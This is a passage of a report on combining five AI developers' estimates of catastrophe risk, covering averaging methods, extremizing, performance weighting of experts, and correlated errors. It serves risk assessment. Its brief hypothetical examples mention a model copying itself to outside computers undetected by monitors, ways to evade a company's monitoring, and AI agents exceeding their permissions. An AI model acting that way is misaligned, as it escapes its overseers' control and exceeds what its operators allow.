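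The log score is also more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Tammet and colleagues explain that each score adds up the losses from wrong decisions over all possible limits. The Brier score gives every limit the same weight, while the log score gives a limit of 1% about 25 times the weight of a limit of 50%. The log score is therefore more relevant for a group with a low limit on catastrophic risk.

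*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared ways to combine predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The geometric pool had a better Brier score than the arithmetic pool or the median, though an extremized version did better still.

The geometric pool also came first on 847 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site:

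| Average | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 |

The differences are small. A forecaster who always gave 66% to the eventual outcome would get a log score of 0.409, and one who always gave it 65% would get 0.438. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the average, lowering even the arithmetic pool's log score to 0.392. In Seaver's much smaller experiment with students, the geometric pool also scored only slightly better than the arithmetic pool before any discussion.

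Recent results from AI forecasters are less favourable to the geometric pool. Peng and colleagues formed 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters and scored them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. The arithmetic pool did at least as well as both forecasters in the pair 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the geometric pool. But the geometric pool came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score for slightly more pairs, 33% compared with 31%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, which combined repeated forecasts of the same question, found no consistent advantage for averaging log-odds.

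### Why probabilities near 1% are different

Part of the geometric pool's success on Metaculus may come from correcting errors specific to that crowd. The site's forecasters used to be underconfident, and the geometric pool tends to be further from 50% than the arithmetic pool. When a later analysis extremized each pool by the factor that suited it best, their Brier scores were the same and the geometric pool did better only on the log score. Metaculus forecasters also tended to overestimate the chance that the events they were asked about would happen, which favours whichever pool gives the lower probability, but AI developers may underestimate the chance of the events they are assessing.

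The Metaculus comparison also used only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it included no estimate like A's. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters, so one person's mistake had little influence. On a panel of five, each developer has a fifth of the weight.

In the running example, the geometric pool's 2.4% would have a better average log score than the arithmetic pool's 6.8% if fewer than about 4.2% of such releases ended in catastrophe. The geometric pool would gain 0.05 on the arithmetic pool with each safe release and lose 1.05 with each catastrophe. It could therefore score better for years and still be the worse estimate. A hundred comparable releases would produce about two catastrophes at a risk of 2.4% and about seven at 6.8%, so no society could test the estimates this way.

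These comparisons show that the geometric pool is a good choice for ordinary questions with many forecasters. None of them covers rare disasters separately, so they provide little evidence on whether five companies should trust a 0.1% risk estimate from one of them.

### Which average suits a panel of five

The choice depends mainly on why the developers disagree. The geometric pool is better if they have similar evidence and their estimates differ because of random errors in testing and judgement. The arithmetic pool is better if they rely on rival theories of how their models behave and can't tell which theory is right.

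Disagreements about AI risk seem to come more from rival theories than from random errors. The sceptics and worried specialists who debated for eight weeks still disagreed widely at the end, largely because they had different views of how the world works. Disagreements caused by random errors should have been easier to resolve.

The arithmetic pool is the better default for irreversible steps. With it, a company gains little by making a low estimate even lower. A company can still raise the result by exaggerating the danger, and the pool will sometimes block a safe release. But the group can reconsider a delay after examining the high estimate, while it can't recall published weights. A developer that has no idea of the risk should say so and leave the answer blank instead of entering 50%.

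The geometric pool would be reasonable if the developers had shown that they could judge small probabilities well and had checked the evidence behind each other's very low estimates. The group should also set a minimum permitted estimate before anyone answers, because that minimum could determine the result.

The median is most useful on a large panel where some answers are probably mistakes and nobody can follow them up. With five developers, the coordinator can ask whether someone misplaced a decimal point. The median also has the serious drawback here that it would stay at 3% even if D and E discovered something alarming and raised their estimates to 50% and 90%.

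A group that uses the arithmetic pool should examine E's reasons first. If E lowered its estimate from 20% to 10%, the pool would fall to 4.8%, just under a limit of 5%.

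## When to make the pooled estimate more extreme

Any average of the five developers' estimates falls between the lowest and the highest. This is a drawback if the developers hold different evidence that points the same way, because someone who had seen all of it would be more confident than any of them. Forecasting researchers often correct for this by extremizing, or moving the pooled estimate further from a starting probability (the prior). On ordinary questions, a moderate correction often improves accuracy a little. For a rare catastrophe, the same correction could turn the geometric pool of 2.4% into 0.38% or 3.7%, depending on the prior the group chooses.

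### Two forecasters and a coin

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the problem with two coins in a basket, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Before seeing anything, both would say 1/2. Each then sees one flip, which lands heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so the odds double from 1/1 to 2/1, and each forecaster says 2/3.

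If they saw the same flip, they have one piece of evidence between them, and the right pooled estimate is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds should double twice, to 4/1, which makes the right estimate 4/5. Any average gives 2/3 in both cases, and nobody can tell which case applies from the two forecasts alone.

Although both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, their average is too moderate when they saw different flips. Each estimate combines the prior with that forecaster's own evidence, so averaging the log-odds keeps the prior at full strength but counts each flip at only half strength. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, make the general point that a weighted average of differing forecasts doesn't match what anyone would conclude from any body of evidence.

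Extremizing puts the lost strength back:

extremized log-odds = prior log-odds + d × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

A factor of d = 1 leaves the geometric pool unchanged. If N forecasters have entirely independent evidence about whether the event will happen, the right factor is N. In the coin example, the prior of 1/2 has log-odds of 0, so a factor of 2 doubles the average log-odds from 0.69 to 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 4/5.

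Separate evidence doesn't always justify such a large correction. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. If two people each see a different flip land heads, both will put the chance of heads at 2/3, but the two flips together justify only 3/4.

### A model of overlapping information

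Real forecasters usually share some of their evidence. In the model that Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use, a large pool of information determines whether an event happens. Some pieces count for it and others against, and it happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of only some pieces. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of forecasters.
- δ is the share of all the information that each forecaster uses.
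- λ is the share of one forecaster's information that any other forecaster also uses.
- δ′ is the share of all the information that at least one forecaster uses.

The typical factor by which to extremize is then

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

The first part of the factor works like a count of independent forecasters, equal to N when their information doesn't overlap and 1 when it overlaps completely. The second part is larger when the group knows much more than any one member. Suppose two forecasters each use 30% of the information. With no overlap, they use 60% between them, and the factor is 2 × √(0.7/0.4), or about 2.65.

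| Overlap (λ) | Information used by the pair (δ′) | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 2.65 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.50 |
| 90% | 33% | 1.08 |
| 100% | 30% | 1 |

The factor also grows with the number of forecasters, though slowly if they share most of their evidence. If five developers each used 30% of the information, and 90% of what each one used was common to all five, the factor would be about 1.2.

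The ideal factor varies from question to question, and the formula gives its median. Sometimes the average is already too extreme. But the median is above 1 whenever the forecasters' information differs, so making the average slightly more extreme is more likely to help than to hurt.

The factor applies to probit scores, which express probabilities as standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. A probability of 50% has a score of 0, and 2.3% has a score of −2. Multiplying probit scores has a similar effect to multiplying log-odds for middling probabilities, but not for small ones. Multiplying the log-odds of 2.4% by 1.5 gives 0.38%, while multiplying its probit score by 1.5 gives 0.15%.

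The model also assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that the prior is one half. Both assumptions are doubtful for developers estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If A's 0.1% reflects overconfidence instead of good evidence, extremizing can make the error worse.

### How the result depends on the prior

A prior of one half suits a coin picked from a basket of two, but someone who knew nothing about a particular release would be unlikely to give it a 50% chance of ending in disaster. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. They therefore define extremizing as moving the average away from the base rate, or how often such events normally happen.

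Many extremizing formulas multiply the pooled log-odds by a factor without a term for the base rate, which amounts to assuming a prior of 50%. Every pooled estimate that starts below 50% then falls, including those for rare catastrophes. The table shows what a factor of 1.5 does to the five developers' pooled estimates under three priors.

| Prior | Geometric pool (2.4% before) | Arithmetic pool (6.8% before) |
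|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 16% |

With a prior of 5%, making the pooled estimates more extreme lowers the geometric pool and raises the arithmetic pool, even though both come from the same five estimates. With a prior of 1%, it raises both, because the developers' estimates are on average higher than the prior.

Extremizing with the wrong prior can do more harm than not extremizing at all. Suppose two developers start from a prior of 1%, see independent evidence of danger and each raise their estimate to 2%. The right pooled estimate is 4%, since each piece of evidence doubled the odds. Multiplying their average log-odds by 2, as if the prior were 50%, gives 0.04%, which is a hundred times too low, while the unadjusted average of 2% is too low only by half.

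*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example of the same error for a likely event. The prior is 80%, or odds of 4/1, and two experts with independent evidence each report odds of 8/1. Each expert's evidence doubles the odds, so the combined odds should be 16/1, or 94.1%. Multiplying the experts' odds gives 64/1, or 98.5%, which is too high because it counts the prior twice.

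Nobody has a base rate for catastrophes caused by releasing a new kind of model. A group could use its own pooled estimate from before the latest round of tests, or ask well-calibrated forecasters who have no access to the developers' evidence. Both are reasonable, but one might produce 1% and the other 5%. The geometric pool lies between them, so the group would not know whether to move it up or down.

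### Evidence for and against extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that random errors have a lopsided effect near 0% and 100%, which pushes the arithmetic pool towards the middle. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the geometric pool. A group worried mainly about such errors could therefore switch to the geometric pool instead of extremizing.

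The other reason affects all three averages. Sensible forecasters know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they make their estimates less extreme. The average of those estimates is also less extreme, even though together the forecasters have seen much more.

Extremizing improved the geometric pool on the geopolitical questions that Satopää and colleagues studied. Their formula has only one parameter to estimate, which limits the risk of overfitting to past data.

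Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their overlapping-information model on forecasts of 123 events by 44 superforecasters. The arithmetic pool had a Brier score of 0.132, the geometric pool 0.128 and the model's extremized pool 0.123. Only 23 of the events happened, so pushing low estimates lower was usually right. They report that averages from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. Team members share what they find, so each forecast already reflects most of what the team knows.

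Results from Metaculus are mixed. On the 847 questions used to compare averages, extremizing the geometric pool by a factor of 2.5 worsened its log score from 0.409 to 0.430. In a later comparison on 899 questions, a factor of 1.5 improved the score from 0.410 to 0.391. That factor was chosen with hindsight, and it may only have corrected the crowd's past underconfidence. When one analyst chose each factor using the previous 100 questions, the results over about 200 recent questions were almost the same as those of the plain geometric pool.

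Neyman and Roughgarden offer a way to choose the factor without past data. They look for the factor with the best worst-case performance across all situations where each extra expert adds less new information than the one before. It rises with the number of experts, from about 1.3 for two to 1.5 for five, and approaches √3 (about 1.73) for a large group.

A pooling method can be judged by the share it guarantees of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20%, taking the mean guarantees 34%, and extremizing the mean guarantees 41%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%, so most of the benefit of extremizing depends on knowing the prior.

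The Metaculus data support this. With Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, the log score on the 899 questions was 0.393 using a prior of 50% and 0.377 using a prior of 36%, the share of those questions that had turned out "yes". Changing the prior improved the score almost as much as extremizing had, though nobody could have known the exact share in advance.

This method is less useful for catastrophic risks for two reasons. Neyman and Roughgarden proved their guarantees for averages of quantities such as economic growth, so applying the factor to log-odds is an extrapolation. Their condition also fails when pieces of evidence matter only in combination, as in the game with the jack, queen and king. For example, one developer might know that a model can copy itself to outside computers, and another might know that the usual monitors would miss the copying. Each fact might be only mildly worrying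 without the other.

The case for a large factor is even weaker when the prior is unknown. Chen and colleagues looked for the log-odds rule with the smallest worst-case error for two experts who have independent evidence. The best rule gives each expert's log-odds a weight of 0.585, which is the same as extremizing the geometric pool by a factor of only 1.17. If the experts' evidence may overlap in any way, no rule does better in the worst case than always answering 50%.

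Even a factor of 1.17 would nearly halve the five developers' geometric pool, to 1.3%. Chen and colleagues measure squared error, which such changes barely affect. If the true risk were 2.4%, an estimate of 0.38% would add only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, though it could easily change the decision. A factor that does well on this measure may therefore work poorly for small risks.

### When to move the estimate towards the prior

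Shared evidence can make an average too extreme, in which case it should be moved towards the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing. In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default on a loan. They start with no idea of the default rate, so their prior is 50%, and each sees the records of two past borrowers. The right estimate is then (defaults + 1)/(borrowers + 2).

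The first analyst sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one default and one repaid loan and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 4/6, or 66.7%, so the group should move its average away from 50%. But suppose one borrower appeared in both sets of records. That borrower must have defaulted, because both of the first analyst's borrowers did. Then only two of three borrowers defaulted, and the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. The group should move its average towards 50%, because it counted one default twice.

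The best combination of forecasts is often less extreme than their average, at least when the forecasters are statistical models. The published version of the work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), reports that this happened in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. It happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below.

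The five developers' estimates fit that pattern for any prior between 0.1% and 20%, because A and E move in opposite directions from it. They can't both be right to do so unless they have different evidence. A group that extremized around 5% would become more confident even though its members disagree about whether the evidence should raise or lower the estimate.

### Developers' private test results

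The best argument for some extremizing is that each developer has tested its own models and kept many of the results private. Suppose five developers start from the same prior, update only on their own independent tests, and all arrive at a risk of 2%. If the prior was 1%, each developer's tests roughly doubled the odds, and all the tests together imply a risk of 25%. If the prior was 4%, each developer's tests roughly halved the odds, and together they imply a risk of 0.12%. The average is 2% in both cases, so it greatly understates the risk in the first case and overstates it in the second.

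This argument is weaker for real developers because they rely on much of the same published research and methods. Their private tests also mostly concern different models. Evidence that A's monitoring works is only weak evidence that E's does, so five such results are not five independent observations of one risk.

If the group is deciding only whether A should release its model, A may be the only member with private evidence. Suppose the prior is 5%, A's tests lower its estimate to 1%, and the other four members stay at 5%. The geometric pool is 3.6%, but the right answer is 1% if A has read its tests correctly. Extremizing by a factor of 5 around the prior would restore the 1%. It would also leave the decision to A, which has the most to gain from reading its tests optimistically.

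A deeper problem is that these models assume everyone starts from the same prior and disagrees only because they have different evidence. The worried specialists and sceptics who debated AI risk for eight weeks evidently started from different priors, and developers may too. If A would have said 0.1% before running any tests, the gap between that figure and a group prior of 5% isn't evidence that the group has yet to count.

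Developers can deal with both problems by each giving two estimates, one from before its private tests and one from after. The group pools the earlier estimates and then adds each developer's change in log-odds at full strength:

pooled log-odds = average log-odds before private tests + sum of the changes

Suppose only developer D has relevant private evidence, a secret test that multiplied its odds by 4 and raised its estimate from 2.7% to 10%. The geometric pool of the developers' estimates before the test is 1.8%, and multiplying those pooled odds by 4 gives 6.9%. The ordinary geometric pool of their estimates after the test is 2.4%, because it gives D's test only a fifth of its strength. Extremizing that pool by a factor of 1.5 around 50% would lower it to 0.38%, even though the group's only private evidence was alarming.

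The coordinator should count similar tests only once and give a reassuring result full weight only after an outside evaluator has checked it. If the developers have already shared their results and revised their estimates, the coordinator doesn't need to make the pooled estimate more extreme, because each estimate already reflects the others' evidence. Teams of superforecasters need little extremizing for the same reason.

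Developers that can't separate their private evidence in this way should leave the pooled estimate as it is. They probably share too much evidence to justify a large factor, and they have no agreed prior to determine which way the estimate should move. If they extremize anyway, they should fix the prior and the factor before anyone submits an estimate, and publish the original pool next to the adjusted one. They should also refuse to release a model when only the adjustment puts the risk below their limit. With a limit of 5%, a factor of 1.5 around a prior of 50% would allow the release by cutting the arithmetic pool from 6.8% to 1.9%, even though no one had learned anything new about the model.

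## Weighting developers by their record on questions with known answers

The pooling methods described so far give every developer the same influence. If E were good at judging AI risks and A bad at it, the group would want E's 20% to count for more than A's 0.1%. But nobody can tell which company is the better judge from its past estimates of catastrophe, because no catastrophe has happened. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way round this problem, called the classical model. It tests experts on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or soon will. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the questions that nobody can check.

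Analysts have since used the model for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It usually improves estimates of quantities like those in the seed questions, but there is much less reason to think it would improve an estimate of a very unlikely disaster.

### How the classical model works

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. A developer predicting a rival's next score on a test marked out of 100 might answer 40, 50 and 60. These values divide the possible scores into four intervals, to which the developer gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

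When the true values come in, the analyst counts how many fell in each interval. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the idea with ten questions. An expert should expect about one of the ten true values to fall outside her outer limits. If three do, she may have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more. The chance of missing at least four is 1%, and of missing at least five, 0.2%.

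The full calibration score uses all four intervals. The formula in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* starts from

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share the expert predicted. The result is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, which analysts approximate with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that the expert's stated probabilities are probably wrong.

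Experts could protect their calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true one, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score is then

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the fraction of that range covered by interval i. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an answer of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions.

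An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates.

### An example with ten questions

Suppose the five developers answer ten seed questions and the cut-off is 0.05. The table below gives invented results, and its second column shows how many true values fell in each interval, from lowest to highest.

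| Developer | True values | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0% |
| B | 0, 2, 5, 3 | 0.036 | 1.8 | 0.064 | 0% |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 51% |
| D | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 23% |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 26% |

A is overconfident, with six of the ten true values outside its limits. B's values tend to be too low. D's ranges are slightly too wide, which lowers its score only slightly. A's information score is four times D's, but D's calibration score is about 300 times A's, so A's narrow ranges can't make up for its poor calibration. Colson and Cooke report the same pattern in real panels, where information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

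With these weights, the arithmetic pool of the five risk estimates rises from 6.8% to 9.0%. But the result depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 8.6% if all five developers keep some weight, 5.1% if only C and D do, and 3% if only C does. A group with a limit of 5% would go ahead only in the last case.

The analyst tries each cut-off and keeps the one whose pool scores best on the seed questions. This often leaves a single expert in the pool. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies, and in 12 of them the best-scoring weighted pool was identical to the best expert's answers.

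The calibration score also ignores the size of a miss. A true value just above an expert's upper limit counts the same as one a thousand times higher, although the larger miss matters far more in estimates of catastrophic risk.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The 33 studies date from 2006 to 2015 and had panels of 4 to 21 experts. The weighted pool beat the equally weighted one in all but one study when both were scored on the seed questions that had set the weights. Using the same questions for both steps favours the weighted pool, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both pools on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted pool did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only 0.1% of the time if the methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting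 with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted pool did better in 42.

The pool with the higher product of calibration and information wins, and the weighted pools had the advantage because their ranges were narrower. Their calibration scores on the held-out questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so 0.43 is respectable. But a group facing an irreversible step has good reason to prefer a range too wide over one too narrow.

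The weights also improved best guesses less than the headline result suggests. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times that of the weighted pool. Most of the weighted pool's advantage came from combining the experts' full ranges, which an equally weighted pool also does. The equally weighted pool's typical error was only about 13% larger than the weighted pool's, even though the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

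Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed in skill or some had just been lucky. For each study, they created 1,000 imaginary panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have been among the top 5% of shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. So experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty, at least across questions of the same kind.

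### Clemen's criticism and the replies

By 2008, analysts had mostly tested the model on the same questions that set the weights. *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) tested it on new ones. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. The weighted pool did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a fair coin would land heads at least 9 times in 14 tosses 21% of the time. According to Colson and Cooke, two later analyses by Lin and Cheng used the same approach. The first found a significant advantage for the weights across 28 studies, and the second found none across 40.

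Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* by splitting the seed questions of 13 large studies in half and using each half to predict the other. The weighted pool won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%, which is still strong evidence.

He also argued that Clemen's test is biased against the weights, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the other's weight. The pool then gives only a 32% chance to tails, the result it has to predict. Likewise, if the analyst removes a head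 instead, the pool gives heads only 32%.

This bias is real, but the example also shows how easily one question can change the weights. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 13 of the questions at a time, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to the entire weight.

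Clemen also asked whether experts have an incentive under the model to answer each question honestly. Honesty gives the best expected score over a long series of questions, but not necessarily over ten. In the example, D could have raised its calibration score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately placing one range far too high, because a well-calibrated expert is expected to miss occasionally.

Scoring each answer separately would remove that temptation, but Cooke objects that it can reward poor calibration. He imagines two forecasters who give the same mix of rain probabilities over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated, because it always rains on days rated above 50% and never on days rated below 50%. Yet the second gets the better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665. Most people planning a picnic would also choose the second forecaster, so the example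 seems to show that a forecaster's usefulness depends on more than calibration.

### Seed questions for AI developers

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend seed questions that ask for predictions in the same field as the real question and resolve soon afterwards. They also recommend that the seed and real questions have the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

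AI development produces many results to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, but treats using these records for long-range questions as an unsolved problem. Three kinds of seed question seem practical for developers.

**The next model's score on a named test.** A good record on this question would show that a developer can foresee new abilities and knows how uncertain its predictions are, but not whether those abilities are likely to cause harm. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on tests of AI research and mathematics but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, probably in part because respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores. The question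 should therefore specify who runs the test. Developers should also predict their rivals' scores instead of their own, which they may already know or be able to influence.

The group could ask developers to predict **how many safeguard failures outside testers will find**, such as the number of separate ways a team will discover to evade a company's monitoring in three weeks. This is closer to the real question because failed safeguards are one of the steps towards catastrophe. A developer that repeatedly predicts too few failures probably trusts safeguards too much. But the count depends on the testers' skill and access, and ten minor flaws may matter less than one that a misaligned model could exploit. The count also wouldn't show how well the safeguards would work against a model more capable than the testers.

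Developers could predict how often AI agents will exceed their permissions over the next six months, using an agreed definition of an incident. Accurate predictions would show that a company understands how often things go wrong in ordinary use. But a company could keep its own count low by not looking for incidents, and frequent small failures may be little help in predicting rare large ones.

The group should mix these types, because the calibration formula treats the questions as independent. If all ten questions were about test scores and AI progress suddenly sped up, every true value might land above a developer's upper limit, and the formula would count a single mistake ten times.

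### Why small probabilities are so hard to score

The group might instead score developers directly on small probabilities. Suppose a developer gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, but the true chance of each is 3%. The probability that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, and the developer's record would then look perfect.

Even when some events happen, they may not show whether a developer's estimates are accurate. If the group stopped trusting any developer that saw three or more of its 100 events happen, it would catch a developer whose 1% estimates should be 3% only 58% of the time. It would also wrongly distrust, 8% of the time, a developer whose 1% estimates were right. Checking whether A's 0.1% should be 0.3% would take about 1,000 questions for the same modest accuracy.

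The classical model doesn't solve this problem, because its outer limits test claims about events with a one-in-20 chance and A's estimate is one in 1,000. Experts also struggle to express very small numbers. Hanea and Nane report that when estimating a tiny percentage, experts may give 0% as their lowest value. If guidance doesn't help, analysts usually add a very small amount, such as 10⁻⁸, so that the calculation works.

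Scoring probabilities for the more common steps is more practical. If a developer says its monitors miss 20% of planted attacks, testing them on 100 planted attacks would give a fairly good idea of whether that is right.

### The 2025 check of forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included both short-term questions and estimates of existential risk, so it can be used to test directly whether forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions can help to judge their risk estimates. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in 2025, scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year.

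Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so pooling helped far more than picking the right group would have.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

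The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term risk. It calculated the correlation between accuracy and the estimates for each risk. It also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100, using bootstrap confidence intervals (calculated by repeatedly resampling the data). All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, luck probably affected the accuracy scores enough to hide a modest link. Still, the results are no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more because of their short-term record.

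Choosing the questions selectively could give a very different answer. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI results gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. Weighting the groups in that ratio would give the experts 98.5% of the weight and raise the pooled chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 1.7%, under equal weights, to 3.0%. But the four results probably reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Counting them as one result, with each group's average probability, lowers the ratio to 2.5 and the pooled estimate to 2.3%.

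### When to use weights

Performance weights are worth using for measurable quantities that resemble the seed questions, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard will stop. The group would need at least ten varied seed questions whose answers no developer can control. It should also test the weights on questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke, who favour performance weights, suggest that equal weights may be better when the performance-weighted pool outperforms the equally weighted one only on the questions used to set the weights.

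Equal weights are safer for combining estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe. No set of seed questions can test that kind of judgement, and on a panel of five, performance-based weights could easily leave the decision to one company. If E had been poor at predicting test scores, its 20% estimate might also get no weight, even if E had found a serious danger in its own AI models.

A bad record is still a good reason to question a developer. If six of ten true values fell outside A's limits, the other developers should ask A why it is confident enough to put the risk at 0.1%. Seed questions can also reveal mistakes that all the developers make, which weighting can't correct. For example, no weighting of the two groups in the 2022 tournament could have raised the pooled chance of Olympiad gold above the experts' 8.6%.

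## How shared errors limit what pooling can achieve

Neither averaging nor weighting can remove a bias that all five developers share. Their errors may also be correlated, meaning that a question that misleads one developer tends to mislead the others. With plausible amounts of shared bias and correlation, pooling five estimates reduces the typical error by only 8%.

### How many independent estimates five developers are worth

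Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources. Suppose n developers are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula for the equivalent number of independent developers:

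n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each developer's error in log-odds has a standard deviation of s, the average of n errors has a variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term in the brackets shrinks as more developers join, but the first stays the same. The average of m independent errors has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

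| Error correlation (ρ) | Worth of five developers | Upper limit for any number (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand developers would be worth less than two independent ones.

Developers can't work out ρ from the five estimates alone, and a pool of correlated estimates looks more precise than it is. In the running example, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.2 in log-odds. If the errors are independent, one standard error either side of the geometric pool of 2.4% gives a range of about 0.9% to 6%. If ρ is 0.6, the differences between estimates reflect only 40% of the variance in each developer's error, and the range widens to about 0.1% to 29%.

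### Adding a shared bias

Write b for the shared bias in log-odds. If b = −1, the developers' odds of catastrophe are typically too low by a factor of about 2.7. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

one developer: b² + s²

average of n developers: b² + s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Pooling reduces the variance but does not change b². The table shows how much pooling five developers' estimates reduces the root-mean-square error when s = 1.

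| | No shared bias | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 55% | 23% |
| ρ = 0.6 | 18% | 8% |

With both a bias of −1 and a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited number of developers would still cut the error by only 11%.

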